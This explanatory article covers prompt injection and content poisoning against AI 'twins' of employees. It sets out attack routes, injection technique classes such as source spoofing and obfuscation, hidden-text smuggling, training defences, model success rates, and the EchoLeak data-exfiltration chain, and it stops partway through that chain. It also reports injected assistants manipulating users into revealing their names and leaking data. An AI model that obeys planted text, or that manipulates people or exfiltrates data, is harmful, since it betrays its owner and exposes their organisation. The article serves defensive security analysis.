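# Prompt injection and poisoned content against AI twins of people

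## What an AI twin is and how it produces answers and decisions

An AI twin is a software system that answers questions, writes messages and makes decisions as one particular person would. It runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it draws on that person's emails, documents and records. Employers buy twins so colleagues can get an answer while the person is away or busy. Some twins can also act for the person, such as by sending a reply or approving a payment. The person a twin represents is its owner. Anyone else whose text reaches the twin is an outsider, whether a colleague, a customer, a stranger or another AI agent.

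A twin has to read what outsiders write to be of much use, but a language model can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection when the text comes from someone without authority over the system. An attacker can also alter the records the twin consults, without adding any instructions, so that its usual process produces a wrong answer.

### Twins of machines and twins of people

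The term "digital twin" comes from engineering. In 2010, NASA defined a digital twin as an extremely realistic simulation of an air vehicle over its whole life. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, reduce the engineering idea to two conditions: a virtual representation of a physical system, and a continuous stream of data that keeps it matched to the system's current state. A car's dashboard display meets both conditions, but a static three-dimensional model of the car, however precise, fails the second because it isn't updated with data from the car.

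An engineer can also measure how far a simulated turbine departs from the real one, but there is no comparable way to measure what a manager would have decided. Annoni and colleagues argue that personalised language models do not qualify as "twins" in any of three senses of the word, the least demanding of which requires only output that people who know the person would plausibly recognise as theirs. This is a serious objection to marketing the models as twins, but it matters less for security. If colleagues accept the twin's reply as the owner's, an attacker who controls that reply benefits even when the likeness is poor.

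In a March 2026 study, Gelfand, Kropotov and colleagues at the security company TrendAI define an "employee digital twin" as an AI system that replicates how a specific employee thinks, communicates and makes decisions. They distinguish it from chatbots and AI assistants. A chatbot has general knowledge and no personality, and anyone may use it. An AI assistant has company knowledge, a personality its operator configures, and the access that goes with a role. A twin has one person's knowledge and manner, answers as that person, and uses its access on that person's behalf.

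A full AI twin would both imitate a person and act for them, but real products can separate these functions. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Meta was developing a photorealistic Zuckerberg for employees to talk to, separately from a "CEO agent" that handles tasks for him. According to The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026), the talking character learns from his mannerisms, tone and public statements, and from his recent thinking on strategy.

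The definition excludes two similar kinds of AI system. Some employers give AI agents human names, email addresses and places on the organisational chart, as The National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace* discusses, but these agents do not copy a particular person. The German company HelloTwin sells "twins" of business functions such as finance or marketing. Its chief executive presents them as something a firm can delegate to, according to Dotson (2026) in *HelloTwin launches 'Digital Authority' to bring governed AI agents to the enterprise*.

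### Three ways to build one

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the person's writing and records. The person's habits end up in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Gelfand and colleagues see theft as the main risk of this method, since a thief can copy the weights and run them elsewhere.

In retrieval, software searches a store of the person's documents and adds the closest matches to the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The model itself does not change. Poisoning is the main risk, because anyone who alters the stored documents can alter the material the twin uses.

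Tool orchestration doesn't need a personal model either. It links a series of prompts and uses access tokens, which are digital keys that let the software act as the owner in a mailbox or an accounting system. Anyone who steals a token can immediately impersonate the owner.

According to Gelfand and colleagues, most twins in production use retrieval or tools, combinations are common, and fine-tuned twins are relatively rare. They also rate tool-based twins as less susceptible to poisoning because external tools, rather than learned behaviour, drive what they do. That seems right for corrupted training data, but it is less reassuring about prompt injection, since a tool that fetches an email or a web page also fetches whatever an outsider wrote there.

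It is hard to establish which method each product uses. Gelfand and colleagues class Viven, a start-up whose twins answer for absent colleagues, as retrieval-based. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Viven raises $35M to create digital twins* (2025) described the same product as a customized language model for each employee, trained on emails, meeting notes, chat threads and internal documents. Product announcements sometimes use "trained on" to mean only "has access to", so Viven may be more likely to use retrieval. The difference matters because an administrator who finds a forged email in a document store can delete it, but one that gets into training data affects the model's weights until the company retrains or replaces the model.

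Twin1, a start-up that launched in August 2026, appears to combine retrieval with tools, though its launch announcement does not describe the architecture. SiliconANGLE's *Twin1 AI raises $20M* (2026) lists the twin's sources as email, meeting records, documents and connected workplace systems, and the apps it works in as Slack, Microsoft Teams, Outlook, Gmail, Google Drive and SharePoint. The owner chooses which sources the twin reads and which colleagues may query it, but does not choose who sends the owner email.

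Other twin products vary in their inputs and users. IgniteTech's MyPersonas adds voice and video to specialist knowledge. HCAMag's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?* reported that Bloor Research offers every new employee a "Digital Me", and that one of these covered a maternity leave. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) described TwinCafe, where a job seeker uploads a CV, a LinkedIn profile and work samples, and recruiters question the resulting twin. TwinCafe's founder expects recruiters to send their own AI agents to ask the questions. Human-resources industry analyst Josh Bersin likewise looks forward to asking one twin to consult others. In both cases, a machine would question the twin, and its messages would enter the twin's context just as a person's do.

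The cheapest way to make a twin is to use only a prompt. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, gave GPT-4 samples of six people's conversations and let those people's friends chat with the resulting twins. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AI YOU Town*, also chose prompting for their research prototype. Prompting works immediately for any user, while fine-tuning is expensive for each person and can damage the model's general abilities. However, over a long conversation, a prompted model tends to contradict its earlier statements and depart from the persona.

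Their remedy is a profile of 22 traits and other attributes that the system keeps revising, together with a memory in three layers (working, episodic and semantic). The system updates each numerical trait by averaging the old estimate and the new reading, weighted by the inverse of their variances. Each new reading comes with a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and the system sets its variance to 1 − *c*, with a minimum of 0.001. Suppose the profile puts the owner's agreeableness at 0.5 with a variance of 0.1, and a new conversation yields a reading of 0.9. At a confidence of 0.9, the two count equally and the estimate moves to 0.7. At a confidence of 1, it moves to about 0.896. The confidence comes from a language model's interpretation of the conversation, so one confident misreading could change the profile a lot. Lin and colleagues try to limit this by discounting traits with only weak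 support in the surrounding context.

### Four layers, and what has appeared since March 2026

Gelfand and colleagues divide a complete twin into four layers of identity.

| Layer | What it holds | Status in March 2026, according to Gelfand and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Expertise, code, processes, skills | Deployed, through retrieval |
| Personality | Communication style, mannerisms | Deployed |
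| Mindset | Decision patterns and logic, inferred from decision logs, meetings and escalations | "Emerging" in one place, "not yet deployed" in another |
| Trust | Who defers to the owner, and whose requests skip the usual checks | Theoretical |

The mindset row is an awkward inconsistency because Robert McArdle and his co-authors call mindset the most dangerous layer. The reason, McArdle explained in IT Brew's *Employee digital twin attacks will be a bigger problem than credential theft*, is that someone who knows how a chief executive made the last 1,000 decisions can predict the next one.

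The study also forecasts that full twins, which model a person's mindset and decide autonomously, will emerge within about six months, by about September 2026. It expects attackers to target twins within 12 to 18 months, and the compromise of twins to surpass credential theft by the end of 2027. It argues that a company can reset a password but not a stolen identity. That argument fits copied weights or a copied archive, but it fits a twin that relies on retrieval and tools less well, since an administrator can revoke the tokens and rebuild the document store.

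Vendors now claim to offer the full twins described in TrendAI's first forecast, within the period it predicted. Twin1 AI (2026) advertises a continuously evolving model of each person's "knowledge, context, and judgment" that can answer questions and act autonomously. But the company also says that customers had been using the platform for over a year, which would mean it predates the forecast, and Viven claimed in October 2025 that its twins could make decisions for employees. If vendors' claims are sufficient evidence, full twins already existed when TrendAI predicted them.

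Twin1 AI's announcement doesn't demonstrate that a twin decides as its owner would. The company relays customers' reports that the platform automates 30–50% of knowledge workers' communications work, which measures volume, and lists human approval among its controls. City AM's *AI startup raises $20m to build 'digital twins' of office workers* describes the product more modestly, as answering questions and carrying out some tasks. The standfirst of Armstrong (2026), *Should you build an AI clone of your CEO?*, describes Meta as launching an AI clone of Zuckerberg, but the column itself describes the clone as still being built.

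TrendAI sells defences against the attacks it predicts, and the study ends by describing its products. This is a reason to discount the dates it predicts more than its analysis. Gelfand and colleagues acknowledge that no compromise of an employee's twin had been publicly documented when they wrote. The two real cases they cite are related but did not involve twins. In one, North Korean operatives used Anthropic's Claude models to invent employees and get them hired. In the other, fraudsters used deepfaked colleagues on a video call to get a finance employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million.

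### One invoice, step by step

A hypothetical procurement manager is allowed to approve supplier invoices up to $10,000. The manager's AI twin has the same limit and uses retrieval and tools.

A packaging supplier emails an invoice for $8,400. The email triggers an ordinary program, which begins to assemble the context. The program puts the persona text at the top, which the manager and her employer wrote when they set up the twin. This text describes her job and writing style and gives her rules for invoices. The twin should approve an invoice if the supplier is on the approved list, the amount matches a purchase order, and the total is no more than $10,000. Otherwise, it should ask her.

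The next step is retrieval. The program has already turned each of the manager's records into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. It now does the same with the invoice and picks the nearest records: the supply contract, four earlier invoices, and an email in which the manager refused to pay for pallets. A simple system of this kind selects records only by closeness, without checking who wrote them or whether they are true.

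The program then adds the twin's memory, which consists of notes the twin saved in earlier sessions. One note records that the manager accepts price differences of up to 2% from this supplier. Finally, the program adds the supplier's email and the text of the invoice.

All of this goes to the model as one run of text. The model first outputs a request to look up the purchase order. The program looks it up in the accounting system, using the manager's token, and appends the result, an order for $8,250. The model then runs again over the longer text. The invoice is $150 over the order, or about 1.8%, which the note in memory permits. So the model outputs an approval and a short reply to the supplier in the manager's style, and the program submits the approval in her name. If the gap had been 5%, a twin that followed its rules would have sent her a question instead.

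A twin's decision logic is the set of facts, criteria, weights, thresholds and precedents it uses to reach a decision. Here, nearly all of that logic was text in the context. The model's weights supplied a general ability to read invoices but very little information about this manager; a fine-tuned twin's weights would hold more information about her. The $10,000 limit may be an exception. If the accounting system rejects larger approvals from the twin, no wording in the context can bypass the limit. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the persona text, the model has to apply it, and other text in the context can influence whether it does.

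### Where an attack would enter

Direct injection is prompt injection that an outsider types into the conversation with the twin. For example, someone at the supplier, or someone posing as a colleague, messages the procurement twin and presents a new approval rule as if it came from the manager.

Indirect injection arrives in content that the twin reads while doing a task. The supplier's invoice could contain an instruction, perhaps in type too faint for a person to notice, to treat the purchase-order check as done. The attacker never talks to the twin and can use any field that an outsider can fill in, including a delivery note or a comment that the accounting system returns as a tool result.

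Poisoned content is documents, records, memories or training data that an attacker has altered to change the twin's later behaviour. It need not contain an instruction. A forged email in the manager's store could show her waiving purchase orders for this supplier, or an attacker could change 2% to 20% in the memory note. The model then applies the manager's rules correctly to false information, and its reasons for the approval look sound.

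TrendAI's study mostly covers other routes. Gelfand and colleagues name hijacking (taking over a twin with stolen credentials, for instance), poisoning, and shadow creation, which means making an unauthorised copy. They mention prompt injection when describing TrendAI's products. They also imagine an attacker who asks a finance chief's twin how much the company could spend without board approval, and gets an answer. That attack needs no injection, because the twin is working as intended for someone who should not have had access to it.

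Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often confuse the two. It means wording a request so that a model does something its developer or operator has forbidden, such as helping with a fraud. The person doing it may be an authorized user. For example, the procurement manager could jailbreak her own twin into drafting a backdated delivery note by presenting the request as fiction. In prompt injection, the model follows an instruction from the wrong source, and the action itself may be ordinary. Approving invoices is part of the procurement twin's job, so a model that reliably refuses harmful requests could still approve a fraudulent invoice for $8,400.

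## Why a language model obeys instructions planted in what it reads

When the procurement twin reads a supplier's invoice, the model receives the manager's rules and the supplier's words as one continuous text. The software wraps each part in special markers that give it a role: "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for whoever sets the task, "assistant" for the model's own earlier output, and "tool" for anything a program has fetched. But only these markers separate the roles, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The model processes a command in a fetched email through the same mechanism as a command from the user.

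A "tool" label has an effect only because training taught the model to respond to it, whereas the accounting system enforces its limits. The model also responds to other features of the text.

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions by authority. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise the ranking from several vendors' documents. The model developer's hard rules come first, followed by the platform's instructions, the operator's prompt and the user's message. Retrieved documents, tool outputs, uploaded files, messages from other agents and automatically saved memories have no authority. Under this ranking, almost everything the procurement twin reads is information it may use but should not obey. This includes the memory note about 2% price differences, which the twin nevertheless applies as a rule.

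Models from 2024 were poor at putting the system message's instructions ahead of the user's. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them with pairs of formatting instructions that no response could satisfy together, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. One instruction went in the system message and the other in the user's message. The test combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict, and each instruction in a pair took a turn in the system message, which made 1,200 cases. Each case was also run in a longer, more realistic wording. Given a single instruction, the models complied 74.8–90.8% of the time. Given both, they satisfied only the system message's instruction in an average of 9.6% of cases for the worst model (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 45.8% for the best (GPT-4o mini). Some of the remaining responses satisfied neither instruction, so the models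 were not always following the user instead.

Stating the priority in plain words helped more than the role label did. When Geng and colleagues used the user's message to name the two constraints and state which had priority, GPT-4o mini obeyed the privileged one 80.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% with the role label alone. This is a security problem because an attacker can also write a sentence about what has priority. The test used harmless formatting requests with no attacker, and its models are now old, so its rates are no guide to current products.

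### Text that sounds like the user

A later study, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), looked for the cause inside the model using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role it has assigned to a piece of text. In ordinary conversations, text with a user label also reads like something a user would write, so a probe trained on them could learn the style and ignore the label. To prevent this, the researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels (the four above and one for the model's private reasoning). Because only the labels varied, the probes could learn only how the labels affected the model's internal activity.

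They then placed users' messages from 200 real conversations under the tool label, where a command in a fetched email would sit. In four models whose weights anyone can download, the probes still rated the messages 76–88% "user" and never more than 20% "tool". Sounding like a user had nearly the same effect inside the models as carrying the user's label.

This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 framings around one fixed command to send out a private file, hid them in web pages, and had an agent summarise the pages. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with the group of framings that the probes rated least user-like and 70% of the time with the group rated most user-like. Framings that simply stated that the text came from the user made up 24% of the set and all of the top 5%.

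A second experiment makes it less likely that the more user-like framings worked only because they were more persuasive. Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer, and the researchers planted text that imitated this reasoning. In the file-sending task, the attack's success rate rose from 0–2% for most of the models to 56–70%. In a separate test with harmful requests, forged reasoning with absurd justifications worked about as well as forged reasoning with plausible ones (60% against 63%). Rewriting the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style cut success from 61% to 10%. If the models had been weighing the argument, success should have depended on how plausible the justification was rather than on the style.

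The probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the finding is unproven for the largest proprietary models. Ye and colleagues argue that models that score well on injection tests have memorised familiar attacks and still do not track where text comes from. They cite earlier findings consistent with this, in which human attackers reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect scores.

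The study's probes rated system text as less "system" the further into the context it stood, and inserting extra system labels did not help, so a rule near the end of a twin's long persona text may carry less weight than one near the start. A twin's document store is also full of requests in its owner's voice, and a regular correspondent knows how the owner phrases them. The experiments used a generic user style, so they did not test whether copying a particular owner's style would make an attack stronger.

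### The attack in symbols

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, define the attack for an agent that works in several steps. In slightly simplified notation, let *s* be the trusted standing instructions and *u* the task. After each action *a*, the agent receives an observation *o*, which is external data such as an email or a database record. At step *k*, the context is

*H*ₖ = (*s*, *u*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ₋₁, *o*₁, …, *o*ₖ₋₁)

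and the model chooses its next action from that. The attacker cannot change *s*, *u*, the past actions or the model. What the attacker can do is insert a string *d* into an observation, and every later context then contains *d*. Call the complete run that follows *r*. Let *A*(*r*) = 1 if the run carries out the attacker's task, and *U*(*r*) = 1 if it completes the user's task; otherwise each is 0. The attack succeeds when *A*(*r*) = 1, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which that happens.

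For the procurement twin, *s* is the persona text with its rules, *u* is the job of processing the invoice, and the observations include the supplier's email, the retrieved records and the purchase order. The manager wants *A* = 0 and *U* = 1, but the two can vary separately. If the twin processes the invoice correctly and also forwards the supply contract to a stranger, both equal 1 and the manager may notice nothing. If it stops work at the first suspicious sentence, both equal 0.

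When the attacker wants a particular decision, such as getting an invoice approved, *A* equals 1 whenever the invoice is approved, even if it deserved approval and *d* made no difference. A fair test must therefore also run the same case without *d* and compare the results. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes an earlier formal treatment that reports success relative to such a no-attack baseline.

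A model's output varies from run to run, so Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's problem as finding the string most likely to succeed. They estimate that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible strings of only 50 tokens, the word fragments that models read. A test can try only a tiny fraction of these, so the success rate it measures is a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve in the same test.

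### Six ways to change how a request reads

Attackers reuse a few methods that keep working. PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, has six classes, each covering a way to make the model comply by changing the rest of the text while the attacker's request stays the same. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 attack texts from 20 public datasets and used a language model to label 8,663 of them. As a check, one author independently labelled a sample of 300. The table gives their results for three sets: attacks from fixed benchmarks, a sample from a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with live defences, and the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agents. An attack can belong to several classes.

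| Class | What the attacker changes | Fixed benchmarks | Contest against live defences | AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction manipulation | The command itself, for instance by cancelling earlier ones or adding a step | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, through fake role labels, system notices or tool results | 35% | 76% | 94% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as authority, urgency or a pretext | 29% | 67% | 89% |
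| Scenario framing | The role or world in which the model judges the request | 14% | 4% | 0% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response, for instance by ruling out a refusal | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text, through encoding or rewording | 5% | 69% | 8% |

An attack on the procurement twin could combine several of these techniques. It might present a waiver of the purchase-order check as a notice from the accounting system (structural spoofing) and add that a shipment will be late without it (social engineering). The contest column matters most for a company with defences, because contestants could see which attacks got through and revise theirs. They relied much more on faking the source and disguising the text than the benchmark authors did. Even so, only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this contest and one other succeeded.

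Damianakis and Psounis explain scenario framing by noting that training gives a model an assistant's role, which affects which instructions it follows. An attacker who supplies another role can weaken that influence. A twin's operator has already replaced the assistant's role with the owner's persona, so a twin might be easier to redirect than a plain assistant.

That is a hypothesis with no direct measurement to support it. PIAtlas classifies texts and does not compare a model with and without a persona. The opposite could also be true, because a narrow persona with explicit rules gives the model something definite to check a request against. An inexpensive experiment could test this by running the same attacks on the same model and tools, once with the persona text and once with an ordinary assistant's prompt.

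### Marking and training the boundary

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the operator's instructions, without changing the model itself. Its developers at Microsoft reported in 2024 that it cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, but warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking can imitate it. A later study by He and colleagues tested a version that wraps external data in delimiters, on the small model Qwen3-4B. Averaged over five kinds of fixed attack in AgentDojo, success fell only from 33.3% to 29.1%. The delimiters gave practically no protection against attacks that fake the chat format, whose success went from 46.2% to 45.7%. One would expect this from the probe experiments, because a marking is just one more cue and the attacker controls stronger ones.

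StruQ fine-tunes the model on examples that contain planted instructions, training it to respond as it would have without them. He et al. trained two small models this way on attacks from automated attackers. The strongest of three new attacks then succeeded on 12.5–20% of test tasks, but the models became worse at ordinary work. SecAlign instead shows the model pairs of responses, one that serves the user and one that follows the planted instruction, and trains it to prefer the first. The original StruQ and SecAlign both trained on hand-designed or templated attacks, which limits what a model learns to resist.

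Collecting more attacks does not necessarily fix that. Developers now often train one model to attack another, then train the target on the attacks that worked. In tests on Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues compared two of these attackers. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the strongest new attack still succeeded on 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. In three of four such comparisons, training against the more successful attacker produced the weaker defence. The researchers' explanation is that an attacker rewarded only for success finds one trick and rewords it thousands of times.

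PIPETTE, their November 2026 method, rewards the automated attacker for new tricks. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and the system builds a dictionary of strategies from these descriptions. A score *E* between 0 and 1 measures how fully the known strategies explain a new attack. The extra reward is *A* × (1 − *E*), where *A* is 0 if the attack fails. A reworded version of an old trick therefore gets almost no extra reward, and an original attack that fails gets none.

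The defending model then learns to check, before it acts, whether what it has just read contains any instruction or attempt to redirect the task, and whether each planned action serves a goal the user authorised. Training also scores each word fragment of the output by comparing how probable it would be if someone had told the model to ignore the planted text with how probable it would be if someone had told it to obey. Fragments that fit the first case earn a reward. A single grade for the whole run gives less guidance, because a model that obeys the attacker and a model that gives up halfway both get zero.

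He and colleagues tested the result with two adaptive searches, TAP and a genetic search. In both, one language model rewrites the attack based on earlier results and another judges how close each attempt came to succeeding, with up to about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the share of 40 AgentDojo tasks on which an attack eventually succeeded.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
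| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign (SecAlign's successor) | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Built-in instruction hierarchy | 50% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Built-in instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

The gpt-oss-20b rows are the most informative because OpenAI trained the instruction hierarchy into that model, and a long search still defeated it on 37 of 40 tasks. PIPETTE reduced that number to four.

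These are good results for a trained defence, but the exact rates deserve little weight. With 40 tasks, an attack with a true success rate of 7% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. The attacking model was also small, at 4 billion parameters, and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. On undefended Llama 3.1 8B, TAP did worse than the fake chat format, a fixed attack that succeeded on 30.5% of a larger set of tasks. A stronger attacker might well do better against PIPETTE, as adaptive attacks have beaten other published defences.

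### Instructions in the owner's own mail

Employers buy twins mostly to handle requests that arrive by mail. For example, the procurement manager forwards an invoice and asks the twin to deal with it, or a colleague asks for last year's contract. A twin that ignored every instruction in its mail could not do this work, so it seems wrong to train a model to treat everything it fetches as mere information.

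The objection is sound against a blanket rule, and He and colleagues measured how such training affects ordinary tasks. After StruQ-style training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 49.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 61.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 15.5%, down from 40.2%. They suggest the models had probably learned to refuse or stop whenever harmless data contained text phrased as a command.

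PIPETTE's second, narrower check allows external text to supply details for a goal the user has authorised, but not to authorise a new one. The twin can send the colleague last year's contract if the manager's standing instructions already allow it to share contracts with him, but it can't skip the purchase-order check because an invoice contains an instruction to do so. Models trained this way completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the undefended ones (64.9% for Qwen3-4B and 41.2% for Llama 3.1 8B), so a model can resist planted commands without becoming less useful.

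Unlike AgentDojo's tasks, however, a twin's tasks often come without a specific request from the user. If the owner's only instruction is to look after her inbox, almost any action could count as authorised, so the second check would rule out little. A harder case is an email from the manager herself that raises the permitted price difference from 2% to 5%. She has the authority to do that, but the message arrives as fetched text, and nothing in its wording proves she wrote it. The model would have to judge the message by how it sounds, which is the weakness Ye and colleagues found.

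A twin could instead accept changes to its rules only through a settings page that requires the owner to log in. If a change arrived by email, the twin would ask her about it. This is less convenient for the owner, but ordinary requests still get through. The surrounding system, rather than the model, would decide who is speaking.

### How often attacks succeed

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel-booking service and a Slack team. It pairs ordinary tasks with attackers' tasks, in more than 900 combinations, and places the attack text where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After each run, a program checks the simulated environment to see whether, for example, money moved, so a model that only announces a transfer doesn't count as compromised. This check is reliable for actions, but it could miss a twin that gives a colleague slanted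 advice without changing any record.

Hofer and colleagues used 80 AgentDojo pairs to compare two automated attacks. GCG uses the target model's weights to calculate which characters to alter, while TAP needs only the model's responses. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, so keeping a model's weights secret gives little protection. Against GPT-5, TAP's success rate was about 5%, rising to 30% within four attempts. Four attempts at 5% each could not exceed 20%, so the two figures evidently count attempts differently. Attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker needs some way to practise on the target, which a twin that answers outsiders' emails may provide.

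Injection attacks succeed much less often against the best models of late 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 5, in which attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The test came from the security company Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the newer model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

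Gray Swan has since published an independent tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's results for the most and least resistant models, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the result for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tracker and Anthropic's system card may not use identical tests, so small differences between their results mean little.

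| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 94.3% | iAfrica |

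Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI measured its newer GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. The second figure implies a 2.87% failure rate on that test, which is not comparable with a rate over 15 attempts. The gap between direct and indirect injection matters for twins because most of what they read is other people's content.

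A tester can repeat attempts without adapting them, for example by running 15 prepared attacks one after another. Fixed attacks have also become too easy for the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models scored too close to perfect on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal further progress. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

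The success rate of attacks also depends on the environment the model works in. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios for browser agents running Opus 5.

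If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The lower result suggests that almost no attack works in some situations, while in others one works quickly, so an attacker may gain more by trying a different document or a different twin than by repeating the same approach. A supplier who emails the procurement twin every working day gets 15 attempts in three weeks.

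## How planted instructions reach a twin

Until 2023, research on prompt injection mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic demonstration of indirect injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content the model will read. The attacker can leave them on a web page or in a file for a search to find, send them by email, or trick a user into pasting them into a chat. A short planted instruction can tell the model to fetch a longer one, so even a small form field can hold enough text for an attack.

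The researchers' targets included Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page was open in the browser. They hid instructions in comments in the page's code, which browsers don't display. One set told the assistant to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. When a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather, Bing Chat answered and then began asking about work and plans. Once it had a name, it urged the user to follow a link containing a code supposedly based on that name. The model came up with the conversational tactics itself, since the planted text set only the goal. Microsoft's filter ended a session if a user typed a jailbreak, but similar text worked when it came from a page.

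Greshake and colleagues tested email attacks on a mock assistant they built, using prepared messages and no connection to real systems. Their demonstrations show that these attacks can work but don't measure how often. Planted comments also worked against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, but much less well in larger programs than in small examples.

The table applies their idea to a twin. The details vary between products.

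| Route | Who can write to it | What the owner sees | What the model reads | What starts the reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents and attachments | Anyone who can share a file or edit one the twin searches | The formatted page, if she opens it | Extracted text, sometimes with comments and the file name | A task that involves the file, or a search that matches it |
| Web pages | Anyone who runs a site or can post on one | Usually nothing, because the twin does the browsing | Page text, often with hidden parts and metadata | A search or a link during a task |
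| Email | Anyone who has the address | The formatted message, or only the twin's summary | Subject and body, sometimes with hidden parts | The email's arrival, a request for a summary, or a matching search |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone whose invitations her settings admit | An entry in her calendar | Title and description | A question about her schedule |
| Tool results and other agents' messages | Anyone who can fill in a field the tool returns, or who controls the other agent | Usually only the outcome | The full result or message | The twin's own request, or the message's arrival |
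| Conversation | Anyone allowed to talk to the twin | Nothing, unless she reads the log | Each message and the earlier ones in the session | Each message |

### Hidden text and ordinary text

A web page or formatted email contains words and code that tells software how to display them. The code can make a browser shrink a sentence until it is invisible or place it far off the screen. The program that prepares the page for a model often discards this code and keeps the words, including the hidden ones.

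Some text is hidden by the choice of characters rather than by display code. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, contains a largely disused block of characters that mirrors the Latin alphabet. Many programs display nothing for these characters, but a model that receives the raw text may decode them as letters, as ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* explains.

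An attacker who hides text risks detection, because a defender can search for words that the page contains but does not show. Visible text avoids that risk and can still work, since an owner who has handed her inbox to a twin may read only the summaries. If she does open the message, a request to compile some project files looks like ordinary office mail. Unlike her, the twin acts on the request without considering who is making it.

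### EchoLeak, from one email to a data leak

Researchers at the security company Aim Security used visible, ordinary-looking text against Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and Teams chats, much as a retrieval-based twin does, and only people inside the organisation can query it. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the chain:

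1. The attacker sends an email with instructions that seem to address the employee. It never mentions AI, and Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts lets it through.
2. The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question that retrieves it. To make this likely, the researchers wrote one long email that repeated the instructions under headings about many office topics, such as onboarding and leave. Software that splits the email into pieces for retrieval can then match different pieces to different questions.
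3. Copilot follows the instructions, picks the most sensitive information in its context, and writes it into a web address that leads to the attacker's server.
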